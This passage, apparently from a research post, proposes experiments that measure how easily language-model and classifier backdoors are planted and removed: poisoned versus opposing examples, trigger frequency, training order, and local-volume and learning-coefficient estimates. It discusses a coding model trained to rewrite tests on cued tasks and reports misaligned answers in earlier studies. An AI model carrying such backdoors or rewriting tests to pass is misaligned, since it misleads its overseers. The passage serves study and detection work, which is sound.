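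This also gives a fairly tight upper limit on the evidence needed to learn the extra condition. A model that ignores the condition and picks German or French at random loses only 0.69 nats per document if the two languages are equally common. If a model mastered the condition after 60 documents, it needed at most about 42 nats of evidence, well below the 100 or so estimated for the word "SUDO" in the poisoned reward model. As researchers add more conditions, the evidence needed should stay low if the prior is weak, but climb with each condition if the prior is strong and the network can compute them all.

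*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* came close to such a comparison, since each of its eight payloads had the same share of every batch. But the researchers did not look for thresholds, and they set aside the cases in which a model failed to learn a backdoor, which might have been the most useful results for studying the prior.

### A trigger that people already use

Another way to vary the opposition is to replace the nonsense string with a phrase from ordinary writing. Suppose one clean document in 10,000 contains the phrase and continues as usual. With a prior gap of 40 nats and 5 nats per example, the straight-line formula gives these thresholds:

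| Clean documents | Opposing ones among them | Threshold, common phrase | Threshold, nonsense string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 million | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,008 | 8 |

If backdoors are easy only because the prior is weak, and the content of the clean data hardly matters, the last two columns should look alike. If missing opposition is important, they should separate as the clean data grow. The point where they separate also gives information about the prior, since the threshold for the common phrase doubles by 80,000 documents with a gap of 40 nats but takes 8 million to double with a gap of 4,000 nats.

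A pretrained model has already seen a common phrase many times, which adds to the gap before the experiment begins. Training models from scratch would therefore be cleanest. Alternatively, researchers could invent a word and insert it into ordinary documents at different rates, so that only its frequency changes between runs.

### The order of planting and opposing

In the removal experiments, the opposing examples came after the poisoned ones. A fuller design would train on the same examples in three orders: mixed together, poisoned first, and opposing first. Since order doesn't affect a Bayesian reasoner's conclusions, any difference in the results would measure how far later training overrides earlier training.

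The two sequential arrangements can also reveal the prior gap, because a larger gap means that removing the backdoor takes fewer examples and planting it takes more. Suppose again that each triggered example carries 5 nats, and consider only the ordinary and planted rules. After 50 poisoned examples, removing the backdoor takes 42 opposing ones if the gap is 40 nats, but only 10 if it is 200. In the reverse order, after 50 opposing examples, planting the backdoor takes 58 poisoned ones if the gap is 40 nats and 90 if it is 200.

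If the network mostly follows its latest examples, a backdoor will be easy both to plant and to remove. Quick removal alone is therefore weak evidence about the prior. Researchers also need to try planting a backdoor in a model that has already learned to ignore its trigger.

Souly and colleagues varied the position of the poisoned examples for Llama, but none of the other examples contained the trigger, so their experiment tested the effect of order without opposition. Their German backdoors are also a reason to test a model repeatedly during later training. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after about 3,000 steps of clean training.

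### A loophole with and without a cue

The last design applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It uses the earlier coding model, which is rewarded for rewriting the tests on some tasks and penalized for it on others. The researchers add a harmless line, such as the name of a fictional project, to the top of some prompts. In one group of runs, the line appears on exactly the tasks where rewriting the tests is rewarded. In a second group, it appears on a random half of each kind of task. A third group doesn't have the line.

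As before, we assume that each episode supplies one nat, that the trick itself has no prior gap, and that tying it to the line costs 40 nats. With 300 penalised episodes, the trick needs just over 40 rewarded episodes to survive in the first group but more than 300 in the others. With 900 penalised episodes, it still needs just over 40 in the first group but more than 900 in the others. If the prior disfavours arbitrary conditions more strongly, so that tying the trick to the line costs 400 nats, the line gives the trick no advantage at 300 penalised episodes. It does give an advantage at 900, because the trick then needs just over 400 rewarded episodes with the line and more than 900 without it.

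In a fourth group, training would penalise the trick on some tasks that carry the line, to test the role of opposition. Each penalised episode should raise the number of rewarded episodes needed to teach the trick by about one. If these episodes removed the trick much faster than that, penalties would protect against loopholes better than the calculation suggests, as long as they were applied to the right tasks.

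All the models should start with the same measurable tendency to rewrite tests. The final evaluation should use new tasks, with and without the line, and give no reward. A model that has tied rewriting tests to the line will do it only where the line appears.

The reward-hacking experiment by Clarke and colleagues was similar but didn't use reinforcement learning. They also tested an instruction that resembled the one from training but didn't describe reward hacking. In the two mixtures with the most misalignment, the model still gave misaligned answers to this instruction 9.5% and 10.7% of the time, against 15.7% for the original instruction and 5.0% in the untrained model. A model in a loophole experiment may also respond to cues that only resemble the one from training, so the tests should include such near misses.

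### Controls

Extra examples usually bring extra training steps. Researchers who add opposing examples can avoid this by removing the same number of untriggered ones, which hardly changes a large training set. When they vary the amount of untriggered text, they need separate runs that match the number of steps for every mixture, not only the largest. They should also test each model repeatedly during training. In most of the runs in which Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, the German answers appeared and then vanished in later passes through the data, so a single test at the end would have missed them.

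The number of poisoned examples in each batch should stay the same across the grid. Otherwise, the extra poisoned examples that denser batches require could look like a change in the prior.

Researchers can test how precisely a model has learned the trigger by giving it strings that resemble the trigger. According to Microsoft, fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often set off language-model backdoors, so "DEPLO" may work where the trigger contained the whole word "DEPLOYMENT". A network that had learned such a loose rule would meet opposition from similar strings in documents that the researchers had counted as silent. In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the opposite corner of half the images without the trigger, so the classifier couldn't treat any white patch as a sign of a 7. Text experiments could insert other nonsense strings into some untriggered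 documents for the same reason.

Every test should use prompts that were not in the training data, to rule out memorisation.

How the model produces its answers also matters. Souly and colleagues sampled from the gibberish models' probabilities, whereas *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* always took the most probable next token, which can make gradual opposition look like a sudden collapse. Recording the probability of the first German word would avoid this problem and take less computation than generating text.

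The table shows how close earlier experiments have come to each of the five designs.

| Design | Closest experiments | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate counts | Souly and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues varied poisoned and untriggered examples | Opposing examples during planting |
| Payloads with equal evidence | *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* planted eight payloads at equal rates | Thresholds, and the evidence in each example |
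| Common phrase | Kim and Lee used a writing style that some clean examples share | A trigger whose frequency the researchers control |
| Different orders | *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* opposed backdoors after planting them | Opposing first, and both kinds mixed |
| Loophole with a cue | Ward and colleagues used toy tasks on which only some prompts allowed a hack | Controlled penalties on the other tasks, and a randomly placed cue |

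### Estimating a network's share of parameter space

All five designs measure the prior indirectly, through what a network learns. Scherlis and Belrose tried to measure something close to it directly. They start from a trained network and estimate the probability that random parameters land in the region around it where networks behave almost the same as it does. They call this probability the local volume.

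To estimate it, they pick a random direction in parameter space and move away from the trained network until its predictions have changed by a set amount, usually an average of 0.01 nats. They record the distance and repeat this for many directions. For a network with $n$ parameters, the ordinary volume of the region is proportional to the average of

$$r^n ,$$

where $r$ is the distance to the edge in a given direction. The main version of the method also weights each point by how likely it is as a starting point for training.

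Volume is hard to estimate because each direction's contribution depends on its length raised to a huge power, roughly the number of parameters. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much. The longest directions therefore make up nearly all of the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose used information from the optimiser to search the flatter directions more often, which raised their estimates. Earlier methods had underestimated the volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

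For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. One was trained normally, while the other, which they call poisoned, was also rewarded for failing on a separate set of images. The base-ten logarithms of both probabilities were of the order of minus a million. By the end of training the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as we would expect if the prior favours networks that generalise. For much of training, though, its volume was the larger of the two, and the order reversed only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to do much worse on new images.

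A "poisoned" network here fails on ordinary new images. It has no trigger or hidden behaviour, so the comparison is between good and bad generalisation. To learn about backdoors, we would need to compare a network that shows the payload after a trigger with one that has learned to ignore the same trigger.

The measurement would also need a test set with many triggered inputs. Scherlis and Belrose used ordinary held-out data to judge whether behaviour had changed. On such data, a nearby network that has lost its backdoor looks the same as one that still has it, so both would count as part of the region and the volume would not reflect the backdoor.

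### Why the estimates may not settle it

The method almost never overestimates a volume, but it may greatly underestimate one, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much. This matters more for backdoors than for generalisation because the differences in volume may be small. On the lower of the earlier estimates, the prior gap for the gibberish backdoor is at most 3,450 nats, or about 1,500 orders of magnitude. If the logarithm of a volume is about a million, a 0.1% error in that logarithm is 1,000 orders of magnitude. A comparison could still work if the method underestimated both networks' volumes by nearly the same amount, but nobody has shown that it does.

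Even a perfect volume would be only part of the answer. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of parameter space, such as networks with and without a backdoor. The chance that training ends in each satisfies

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)} ,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the share of random starting points in a region and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has made that region more or less likely than it was at the start. The first term on the right compares volumes. The second depends on the data and the optimiser. Even when both regions fit the data equally well, an optimiser can favour one of them. Clarke and colleagues' contrasting results with AdamW and SGD suggest that for some backdoors this term is large.

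Later tests of local volume were discouraging. EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, trained networks of different designs on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). Two designs had similar local volumes, but one was more likely to go from memorising the sums to solving new ones. The group doubted that any single number could capture a network's inductive bias.

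In a second follow-up, EleutherAI used the method to look for models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group had expected random changes to the weights to affect these models' behaviour more than that of aligned models. The changes affected it slightly less, and the difference was too small to identify the misaligned models well. The group also tried to detect anomalous inputs by their small local volumes. This method ranked an anomalous input as more anomalous than a normal one only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the best alternative did so 76% of the time. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue the work.

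### The local learning coefficient

A related measure asks how quickly the region around a network shrinks as the standard for belonging to it gets stricter. If $V(c)$ is the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum, then for small $c$

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. In one dimension, a loss that rises with the square of the distance gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and a flatter one that rises with the fourth power gives $\tfrac14$. Lower values therefore go with flatter, simpler solutions. Researchers estimate the coefficient by adding noise to the training updates, holding the network near its starting point, and recording how much the loss goes up on average.

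*Interpreting Complexity*, a post on this technique, scored each input separately. The author trained a small network on handwritten digits, 10% of them mislabelled, so the network had to memorise those cases. The mislabelled digits scored clearly higher, meaning that small changes to the weights disrupted the network's answers to them more. The post reports that the same score flags trojan inputs (inputs that set off a backdoor) that a large language model has memorised.

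This is the closest that these measurements have come to a backdoor. It suggests that triggered behaviour can be unusually fragile, although EleutherAI's failure with anomalous inputs is a reason not to assume that it always is. The score also compares inputs within one trained network, whereas the prior gap depends on how the volume of networks with the backdoor compares with the volume of those without it.

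A small image classifier would be the best place to make that comparison. Researchers could train two copies from the same random parameters, one on patched digits with false labels and the other on the same patched digits with correct labels, adding the same clean digits to both training sets. They would then estimate the two volumes on a test set that is half patched. They would repeat this from many starting points, because a rule's prior is the sum over every region of parameter space that implements it. The difference in log volume would be a rough estimate of $G$.

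Multiplying the intercept from the grid of poisoned and opposing examples by the evidence per example would give an upper limit on the same quantity. If the volume estimate were far above that limit, either the volumes would be wrong or the optimiser would be favouring the backdoor.
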